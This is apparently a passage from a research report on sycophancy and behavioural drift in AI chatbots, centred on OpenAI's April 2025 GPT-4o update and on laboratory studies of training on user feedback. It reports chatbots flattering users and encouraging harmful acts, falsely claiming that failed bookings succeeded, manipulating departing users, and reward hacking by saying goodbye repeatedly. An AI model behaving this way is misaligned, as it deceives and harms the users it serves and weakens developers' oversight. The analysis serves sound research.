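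Chai, another companion app, is harder to classify. In 2023 its developers described training a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking. The chatbot drafted several replies and the app sent the one with the best score, which made conversations longer. The developers wanted longer conversations, so that result isn't drift. But if clingy replies kept people talking, the chosen replies may also have become clingier. That change would be unintended, and it could build up if the company kept retraining the scoring model on new conversations. Figures on conversation length can't show whether this happened, because they don't measure what the replies said. Meta has also trained a model on users' reactions.

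*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt. A single audit can't show whether the designers wrote this behaviour in, training on engagement produced it, or it developed within particular relationships.

Repeated audits could separate some of these causes. Each month, researchers would put the same questions to a new account and a long-used one. They would also give each month's notes from the older account to a frozen model with a fixed prompt. The table shows the pattern each cause should produce.

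| Cause | New account | Old account | Frozen model with the old account's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator changes the model or prompt | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| The developer retrains on user feedback | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| A habit builds up in the notes | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |
| The user starts asking for different things | Stays the same | Changes only if the notes record it | Changes only if the notes record it |

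An operator's deliberate change and retraining on feedback produce the same pattern, so telling them apart requires a dated list of the company's changes. Comparing old and new accounts can also fail. After March 2023, older Replika users could choose a version that new users couldn't get, so their companions might have behaved differently even with identical notes.

### Month-long trials measure the users

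OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a controlled trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

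People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. But participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led to the extra use rather than the other way around. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the season or the holidays could explain the decrease.

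All of these outcomes are changes in people, so they don't show whether GPT-4o would have answered the same message differently on day 28 than on day 1. The replies alone could mislead an analyst, because chatbots tend to mirror the emotional tone of a user's messages. If participants grew warmer towards the chatbot over the month, its replies would probably have grown warmer too, even if neither its weights nor any saved notes had changed.

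*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested whether chatting with Replika for three weeks, rather than playing word games, affected people's social lives. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Records that cover only active accounts would omit these people, some of whom may have quit because their companion had changed for the worse.

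The design of *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) could easily be extended to measure drift in the chatbot. Participants talked to the same study bot once a week for a month. The researchers gave it the logs of earlier weeks, so they know exactly what was in its context each time. They asked participants how they perceived the bot, but they could also put a fixed set of questions to copies of it with no logs, one week of logs, two weeks and so on. That would produce a drift curve for each participant, based on real conversations.

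### The records that outsiders lack

European data protection law gives users the right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, which they can pass on to outside researchers. Dash and colleagues obtained the histories of 80 ChatGPT users this way, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The files include the conversations, the time of each message, the model that answered and any ratings the user gave. Researchers could use such histories to repeat the students' sycophancy test after 30, 60 and 90 days, with the same frozen model answering each time.

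Donations have limits. The 80 donors came from a website for paid research participants, and people with something to hide are less likely to volunteer. Dash and colleagues found the memories by searching for calls to the tool that saved them. ChatGPT's memory now depends on a background process that revises the notes, and the same search may miss those changes. Researchers also can't simply publish what they receive, since 28% of the memories contained personal data and 35% of the participants had health information in theirs.

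Even a complete donation would probably leave out several things that a test of drift needs:

- the exact text the model received with each message, including hidden instructions and the notes as they stood at that moment
- a dated list of changes to the model, the prompt and the memory system, including experiments that reached only some users
- a random sample of accounts, with those that closed and those where nothing changed
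- working copies of the old models, to rerun earlier conversations.

*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of spoken assistants, suggests that future evaluations follow the same users while recording changes in the agent's state. To do this, a company could ask a random sample of users for permission, copy their saved notes on the first day of each month, and ask the agent the same test questions with each copy. It could then publish only the scores, without releasing any conversations.

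Asking 20 questions a month for each of 2,000 accounts over six months would take 240,000 replies from the current model and another 240,000 from a frozen one. The company could report the results by account age and amount of use, in groups of at least 100 accounts, along with its list of changes and the number of users who left. Small groups and rare answers can still identify people, so it should withhold those or add random noise to them. Outside researchers would write the questions and grading instructions, and could register the predictions of their compressed experiments before seeing any scores.

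The fixed questions in such a release could miss a kind of drift that nobody thought to ask about, and a company that knows the questions could train its model to answer them well. Outsiders would also have to trust that the company ran the test as described, unless an independent auditor could inspect a sample of accounts on the company's premises. If the scores changed, the company could rerun the copies with each account's notes restored to their first-month version, which would show how much of the change the notes caused.

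## The GPT-4o sycophancy shift of April 2025: what the record shows

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, and reporters later interviewed its staff, so outsiders know more about this change than about most changes to commercial models. A hindcast would repeat the training from the pre-update model to test whether the same shift appears. Researchers can judge the result only if they know what the original shift was and how large it was.

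### From rollout to rollback

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, and the company released one that staff called HH. It replaced GG, a version from late March. The dates below come from both this account and OpenAI's.

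| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to roll out HH |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete, and chief executive Sam Altman announces a better personality |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides that the behaviour is unacceptable and, late that night, changes the system prompt to curb it |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback to GG begins and takes about 24 hours |
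| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer one |

Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

According to the newsletter Interconnects, the whole episode lasted about three and a half days, but only replies from about Friday to Sunday evening show how HH behaved for everyone under its original system prompt. From late Sunday, HH ran with a different system prompt. During the rollback, some people had HH and others had GG, and free users got the older version back first, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*.

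### What OpenAI said about the cause

OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains a model, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals determine which replies the training favors.

OpenAI's shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer explanation lists several changes that had each looked beneficial, including those to user feedback, memory and data freshness. Its account of the cause is more cautious, and some of its claims are much firmer than others.

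| Claim in the longer explanation | How firmly OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | Stated as fact |
| The combined changes tipped the model into sycophancy | An "early assessment" that each "may have played a part" |
| Together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | Something OpenAI believes |
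| User feedback amplified the shift | Likely |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. None of these accounts describes the most direct test, which would be to retrain HH without the new signal and see whether the flattery disappears.

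Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. In an invented example, a candid reply to a weak essay scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on clicks, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. One change gives clicks 20% of the total weight. Another, perhaps a new set of warmer example conversations, raises the flattering reply's primary score to 0.7. The candid reply still scores higher after either change alone, but after both, the flattering reply scores 0.74 and the candid reply 0.72.

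| Changes made | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Clicks added | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Warmer examples added | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The flattering reply wins only in the last row. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them into one model, so something like this could have happened. A hindcast also needs the real weights. With clicks alone, the flattering reply would start to win once the weight on clicks passed about 29%, so two laboratories that guessed 25% and 35% would reach opposite conclusions.

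OpenAI's posts also leave it unclear whether the company had trained its models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks before this update. In the first post, OpenAI describes this feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it says the update introduced an additional signal based on it. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in another way. In that case, GG had already learned from users' approval, and a hindcast that started from a model without such training would start from the wrong model.

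### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered areas including mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and HH generally did well on them. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy.

OpenAI then tested the most promising candidates on small groups of users in A/B tests. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily.

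These results could not expose the fault, because the A/B tests measured much the same thing that training rewarded. A test that counts clicks records undeserved praise as an improvement if users like it. Choosing the most popular of several candidates makes this worse, because it favours the one that flatters most effectively. To find the fault, OpenAI needed a measure that didn't depend on user approval, such as whether the model praised an essay that independent teachers had marked as weak.

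The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH by hand and thought something was off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway because the users who tried it had responded well.

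Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time and resources for safety testing by then. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for sycophancy. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

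The answer may depend on the test. *Syco-bench* measures four things: whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position towards the user's, favors ideas presented as the user's, and goes along with delusions. Models' scores on the four are only weakly related, so HH could have passed one test and failed another, and a hindcast could reproduce one kind of sycophancy without the others.

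### Did users like it or hate it?

The A/B testers liked HH, yet its public release brought a wave of complaints. One possible reason is that an average can hide a minority's strong dislike. If 55% of testers mildly prefer a version and 45% can't stand it, the version wins the comparison, but the 45% complain publicly. Flattery may also please people at first and irritate them by the twentieth reply. OpenAI said in its first post that it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve, which fits this second explanation.

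*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) suggests that people do not always reward flattery. In its experiment, 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first inclination. The gap was 59 points for a version that the experimenters had told to be more sycophantic. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

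This result doesn't contradict OpenAI's A/B tests, because the participants wanted help with specific decisions and nobody knows where HH would fall on the same scale. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as people want. If approval rises with flattery up to a point and then falls, an experiment whose simulated users always prefer more flattery would exaggerate the shift, and its design would determine the outcome in advance.

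### One abrupt update, with a history

HH was a single update, trained partly on feedback from use, that reached hundreds of millions of people in two days, not an agent that drifted over months. It is closer to the homework assistant whose developer retrains it on students' clicks than to the bicycle-shop agent that rewrites its notes. A successful hindcast would support the compression of feedback training but would provide very little evidence about drift through memory.

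Time is also easier to handle here than in most comparisons with a deployment. OpenAI collected clicks over a period it hasn't specified and then trained on them for a single release. A laboratory can do the same without deciding how many sessions equal a week, and it has to compress only the collection of the clicks.

But the episode has a longer history. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. On 27 April, the day before the rollback began, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG, the version OpenAI was about to restore. OpenAI kept GG partly to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding.

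A comparison of GG with HH would therefore measure only the last step of the shift. A hindcast should predict that sycophancy falls to GG's level after the rollback, not to zero. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these were not confined to the few days HH was deployed, so they don't show how much worse HH was than GG.

In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The updates that caused no outcry could serve as control records if OpenAI measured their sycophancy afterwards with the same test.

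### What outsiders measured

The natural target for a hindcast would be the affected and restored versions' scores on the same test, but the outside evidence falls well short of such a comparison.

CNN (2025) asked the restored version whether the reporter was a god. ChatGPT offered some metaphorical senses in which she might be, then said there is no evidence that anyone is a literal deity. This is a single reply, and there is no answer from HH to compare it with.

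Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) took much more careful measurements in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, but only after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after OpenAI withdrew HH. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Research assistants graded each reply for sycophancy, reinforcement of delusions and six other behaviours. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much negative behaviour as GPT-5, after weighting for severity.

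Their other results show that April's figures would be hard to reconstruct. When they reached GPT-4o through the API, the connection that programmers use, its negative behaviour was nearly twice as intense as in the chat interface. One API endpoint's behaviour also reversed completely between two tests two months apart. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that by late September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned sensitive. If the tests came after that change, some of the chat replies labelled GPT-4o may have come from a different model.

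Users' posts can't replace records of how the model replied. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 Reddit posts and found that reports of emotional attachment began to rise soon after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. That fits a longer build-up, but it measures only what people chose to post about. Their charts also average over 30 days, so the three clean days of HH make up at most a tenth of any point. Users' memories are even less reliable. One Reddit user quoted by Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, recalled the April release as objective and complained only about versions after May.

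The most promising source is *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), for which 300 people donated their ChatGPT histories, about 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026. If these were spread evenly, there would be about 700 a day, or 2,100 over HH's three clean days. Graders who didn't know the dates could score those replies for sycophancy, along with replies from the weeks before and after. This would probably be enough to detect a rise in the share of sycophantic replies from, say, 10% to 15%. Donors could also share their ratings of replies, so the team might be able to check whether flattering replies got more thumbs-up.

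Karnam and colleagues have not measured sycophancy. Because they do not share their data with outsiders, they would have to grade it for sycophancy themselves before deleting it, which they plan to do within three years of the project's end.

### What a hindcast needs, and what is public

| Ingredient | What outsiders have |
|---|---|
| Starting model (GG) | No fixed copy. The newest dated version of GPT-4o is from November 2024 |
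| Users' clicks | No data, and no figures for how many OpenAI used or from which months |
| Reward signals and their weights | The existence of a new click signal and a weakened primary one, without numbers |
| Other changes in the update | General descriptions, such as memory and fresher data |
| Rejected candidates | Only that HH beat a handful of others in A/B tests |
| Affected model (HH) | Screenshots and anecdotes, plus any replies in privately held histories |
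| Before-and-after scores | None on a common test |

The starting model was available to programmers for a while from March 2025, when OpenAI offered the version then used in ChatGPT under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI planned to release the same improvements as a dated model that would stay fixed, but Wu found that it had not done so by the time it removed chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026. A laboratory that starts from the November 2024 version has to reproduce both the March and April changes without the data for either.

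Outsiders can therefore test a hindcast only on the direction of the change, which is the easiest grade of agreement. They can train another model on approval and see whether it becomes more sycophantic. They can't calculate a symmetric multiplicative error, because there is no observed rate to divide by, and they can't confirm the cause, because OpenAI's own explanation is provisional. The direction is also easy to guess now that the outcome is known.

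OpenAI could do much better if it still has both versions and the training data. It could retrain HH without the click signal, then without each of the other changes in turn, and score every version on the same questions. Even without new training, OpenAI could publish the scores of GG and HH on one sycophancy test, which would give outside laboratories a number to aim for.

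## Whether laboratory training on user feedback reproduces the shift

As of December 2026, no hindcast of the April 2025 shift appears to have been published. But several teams have trained models on users' approval, and their results show which details of such an experiment matter most.

### A warning five months earlier

In November 2024, five months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. In each round, a second language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the well-rated replies and away from the badly rated ones, and used the new version in the next round.

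They built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a good rating:

- In therapy talk, the user wants encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use or theft.
- In booking assistance, the booking tool fails. The user can't see this and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions an error.
- In action advice, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and is in a better mood after doing it.
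- In political questions, the user likes to hear agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of smoking and agreed with extreme political views. The direction of the change is unsurprising, since the simulated users rewarded such replies. The speed is more informative, because safety training initially made most of these replies very rare.

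The best-known result comes from a version of therapy talk in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from clues in their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice.

Two remedies worked only in part. Mixing in public safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training material, improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. But in booking assistance, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began persuading users not to take their trips, which is harder to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on ratings, even for the most harmful versions of the chatbot.

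The experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues matched the direction of the change, which is the easiest kind of agreement to achieve. Its results were public before the event, so nobody could have adjusted the experiment to match it, which is a real advantage over a hindcast. But the researchers gave a warning rather than a forecast. They did not predict how any particular product would change, or by how much, and their experiment could not distinguish an update that would go wrong from a harmless one.

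The harm was also easier to notice. A chatbot that misbehaves with 2% of its users looks normal to the rest, but HH, OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o, flattered users so openly that complaints began at once.

### Flattering a few users or everyone

A later experiment may explain that difference. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They did not tell the model what each user wanted, and they varied only the share of these validation seekers, from none to half.

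The next test used 500 Reddit posts in which, according to other readers, the posters had behaved badly. Before training, the model told 34% of these posters that they were not in the wrong. After training without validation seekers, the figure was 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points.

The trained model became readier to side with all users, not just those who wanted validation. The rate at which it sided with users rose by 11 points for people who had asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points for people who had made no such request. The model could still distinguish guilty authors from innocent ones as well as before, but it sided with both more often, which means its standard for siding with someone had dropped. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the shift occurred mostly with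 users who wanted validation, much as it had in the earlier chatbot.

A thumbs-up on ChatGPT doesn't show what the user privately wanted. Saved memories and earlier messages may give some clues, but a general lowering of standards is the more natural prediction for HH and fits the public complaints better.

The experiment also shows that a laboratory could easily miss the shift. On a standard set of sycophancy tests, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original, while their rate of siding with people at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. Length of training mattered too, because the change was visible by step 30 of 100 when half the users sought validation, but only by step 60 or 100, depending on the run, when a quarter did.

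Results also varied widely between runs with identical settings. In two runs with 50% validation seekers, the rise among users who had asked for honesty was 11 points in one and 21 in the other. A hindcast based on a single run would therefore give a poor estimate of the size of the effect. All the users were simulated, so the study can't show how many real users click the way validation seekers do.

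### Real reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, first posted in May 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on real user reactions, the hearts or "Love reactions" that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Meta used a million examples to train a reward model, a program that scores replies, to estimate how likely a reply was to receive a heart.

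They then made three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | None | 1.53 | 0.72% |
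| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't left. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

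The 28% increase is well established, but the 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the team assigned users, not prompts, to the three versions. Reactions from the same person tend to be similar, so the true interval is probably wider.

The study measured hearts, helpfulness, safety violations, wrongful refusals, length and tone, but not sycophancy. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A cheerful reply can still tell someone that their business plan is bad, so the change in tone doesn't show that sycophancy increased, though the two may well go together. The reward model was poor at separating true answers from false ones and sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, so it probably did little to prevent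 flattery.

If Meta kept the replies from its test, it could settle the question without training any models. Graders could score a few thousand replies from each version for sycophancy, without knowing which version wrote them. Because Meta assigned users to versions at random, a statistically significant difference in scores would show that the weight on hearts affected sycophancy. This would provide the before-and-after comparison that is missing for GPT-4o, with real users and a known weight on their feedback.

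### When training on a reward increases sycophancy

In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the three researchers work out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers learn a reward from people's preferences and train a model to earn more of it. In an idealised version of this training, the new probability of reply y to prompt x is

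π<sub>new</sub>(y | x) = π<sub>old</sub>(y | x) × e<sup>βr(x, y)</sup> / Z

where π<sub>old</sub> is the probability before training, r is the reward, β is the strength of the optimisation, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training of this kind makes highly rewarded replies more common at the expense of the others.

Now let g be 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 for any other. The change in the share of sycophantic replies is

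Cov(g, e<sup>βr</sup>) / Z

where Cov is the covariance, calculated over the old model's replies. It is positive when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highly rewarded ones. Sycophancy then rises, and otherwise it falls or stays the same.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose 30% of a model's replies are sycophantic, each earns 0.5 more reward than an honest reply, and the optimisation strength is 2. Every sycophantic reply gains a factor of e<sup>2 × 0.5</sup>, or 2.72, relative to the honest ones. The new share is

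(0.3 × 2.72) / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 54%

With the same reward and a starting share of 1%, the new share would be only 2.7%. A hindcast starting from a model that rarely flatters could therefore produce a very small shift even if its reward signals matched OpenAI's exactly.

The same formula can illustrate the weakened primary signal in OpenAI's explanation. Suppose the primary signal penalises a sycophantic reply by 0.4 and user feedback favours it by 0.5. If feedback has a share w of the total weight, the net advantage of sycophancy is

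0.5w − 0.4(1 − w) = 0.9w − 0.4

This becomes positive once w passes 44%. The table shows what happens to a model that starts at 30% sycophantic replies.

| Weight on feedback | Net advantage of sycophancy | New share, optimisation strength 2 | New share, optimisation strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.13 | 25% | 3% |
| 40% | −0.04 | 28% | 16% |
| 50% | +0.05 | 32% | 54% |
| 60% | +0.14 | 36% | 88% |

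Moving the weight from 40% to 50% hardly changes the share of sycophantic replies when optimisation is weak, but more than triples it when optimisation is strong. A modest change to a recipe could therefore produce an abrupt shift, and two laboratories using the same weights could get different results because one optimised more strongly. OpenAI's account is coherent, but these numbers are not evidence that it is correct.

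The example also gives every sycophantic reply the same reward. In practice rewards vary, and strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring replies. A few very well-worded sycophantic replies can therefore increase sycophancy even if the average sycophantic reply scores worse than the average honest one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia trace the reward advantage to the people who compare replies. The advantage depends on how they choose between a reply that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects the user, with strong preferences counting more than mild ones. For example, raters might prefer the agreeing reply by 55% to 45% in nine comparisons out of ten, but the correction by 95% to 5% in the tenth. The usual method for turning choices into rewards averages log-odds, so the correction would get a higher reward on average (agreement's average advantage is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94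 = −0.11).

The researchers tested the theory with public reward models and factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreeing replies scored higher on average than corrections. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average score and reduced it on the rest.

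Training on approval can make a model more or less sycophantic. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that, in one case, selecting replies with a reward model called Starling made a model's comments on poems less sycophantic. Starling had learned only from artificially generated preferences, which may explain why sycophancy fell. Researchers should check whether their own reward favors sycophantic replies before predicting a shift.

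### Which way real feedback leans

Evidence from public data is mixed. A team at Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*) examined three datasets in which people chose between replies. For each dataset, they calculated how much more often people preferred the more validating reply than the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare two chatbots. It was 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

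Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A laboratory using these public datasets could therefore get a sycophantic model from Chatbot Arena and a slightly blunter one from Community Alignment.

Chatbot Arena's votes are probably closer to ChatGPT's clicks, because the voters judge replies to their own questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that such voters produce more sycophancy than independent raters do, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that agrees with it. They haven't tested this, and the three datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether it is true.

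Ratings from real users also provide some evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied Claude.ai conversations in which the assistant risked disempowering users in ways they would regret. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than usual. However, disempowerment overlaps with sycophancy but isn't the same thing, and users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

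Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran 40 training experiments in which a language model, rather than users, supplied the reward. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote two sets of grading instructions for each, one to reward the value and one to reward its opposite. They trained a copy of the small model Llama 3.2 3B on each set.

After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained away from them. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, and was still growing when training stopped.

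The team had deliberately chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy. When they tested 20 values picked at random, some increased it and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a pleasant-sounding reward can increase sycophancy without anyone intending it. It used no user feedback, so it neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's explanation.

OpenAI's update also changed memory, and the same study has a result relevant to that change. Without any training, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. That is more than twice the gap from 1,000 steps of training, although the models and comparisons differ. A hindcast that omitted memory could therefore miss a large part of the shift.

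### What the training stages add

Developers usually train a chatbot first to predict ordinary text (pretraining), then to imitate good replies (supervised fine-tuning), and then to produce replies that people or other models prefer (preference training). Some add a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. OpenAI's update is mainly relevant to the debate about preference training, but several studies from late 2026 suggest that much of a model's sycophancy is present before that stage.

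*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three small open models after each stage. The table gives their scores on a test of social sycophancy, which includes validating users' feelings and accepting their assumptions.

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
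| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought by far the largest increase on this test. Across all three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. But on a test of whether models abandon correct answers in mathematics and medicine, all three had lower sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning than after pretraining. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, the largest increase for OLMo 3 came in the final stage of training.

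In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with the same OLMo 3 model. They asked it factual questions it could answer correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training.

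Blank and colleagues traced most of this to the models that wrote the example replies. In about half of the training data, a large model wrote the preferred replies and a small one wrote the rejected replies, and the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. When they trained on that part of the data with the labels reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%. Almost none of the examples showed a user objecting, so a person checking the data for sycophancy would have found nothing wrong.

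Much of the disagreement arises because the tests count different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families and found two behaviours with separate origins. Models tend to favour B when the prompt contains "I think the answer is B", and pretraining alone produces this. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objects appears mostly in later training. It can begin during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training increased it in one family and decreased it in another.

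None of this contradicts OpenAI's account, because the stage studies examine how a model first becomes sycophantic, while OpenAI was explaining why one finished version was more sycophantic than the last. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 60% for sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning and 62% after preference training, and that an update then raises the score to 75%. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the final score, but it needn't have caused the jump from 62% to 75%. The models in the stage studies also learned mostly from text and preferences supplied by other models, so the studies can't show how training on users' clicks would have affected them.

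However, the studies suggest a cause that OpenAI's account does not rule out. OpenAI says that post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and that each major update involves new post-training. HH may therefore have learned from different example replies than its predecessor did, and the "fresher data" in OpenAI's list could include them. If those replies were more flattering, part of the shift came from imitation, and reducing the weight on clicks would not have removed that part.

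### A hindcast that outsiders could run

Outsiders could test OpenAI's explanation on an open model. A suitable choice is OLMo 3 7B, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The team would first train an ordinary version from the pretrained model, with a reward for correct and helpful answers as the primary signal. This stands in for GG, the version that HH replaced. They would then repeat the training with three changes that resemble those OpenAI listed:

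- a reward signal based on user feedback
- newer example replies for supervised fine-tuning
- user profiles in the training prompts, to imitate memory.

Testing every combination of the three changes takes eight recipes, including the one with no changes. Zhang and colleagues saw large differences between runs, so the experiment uses five runs of each recipe, or 40 in total.

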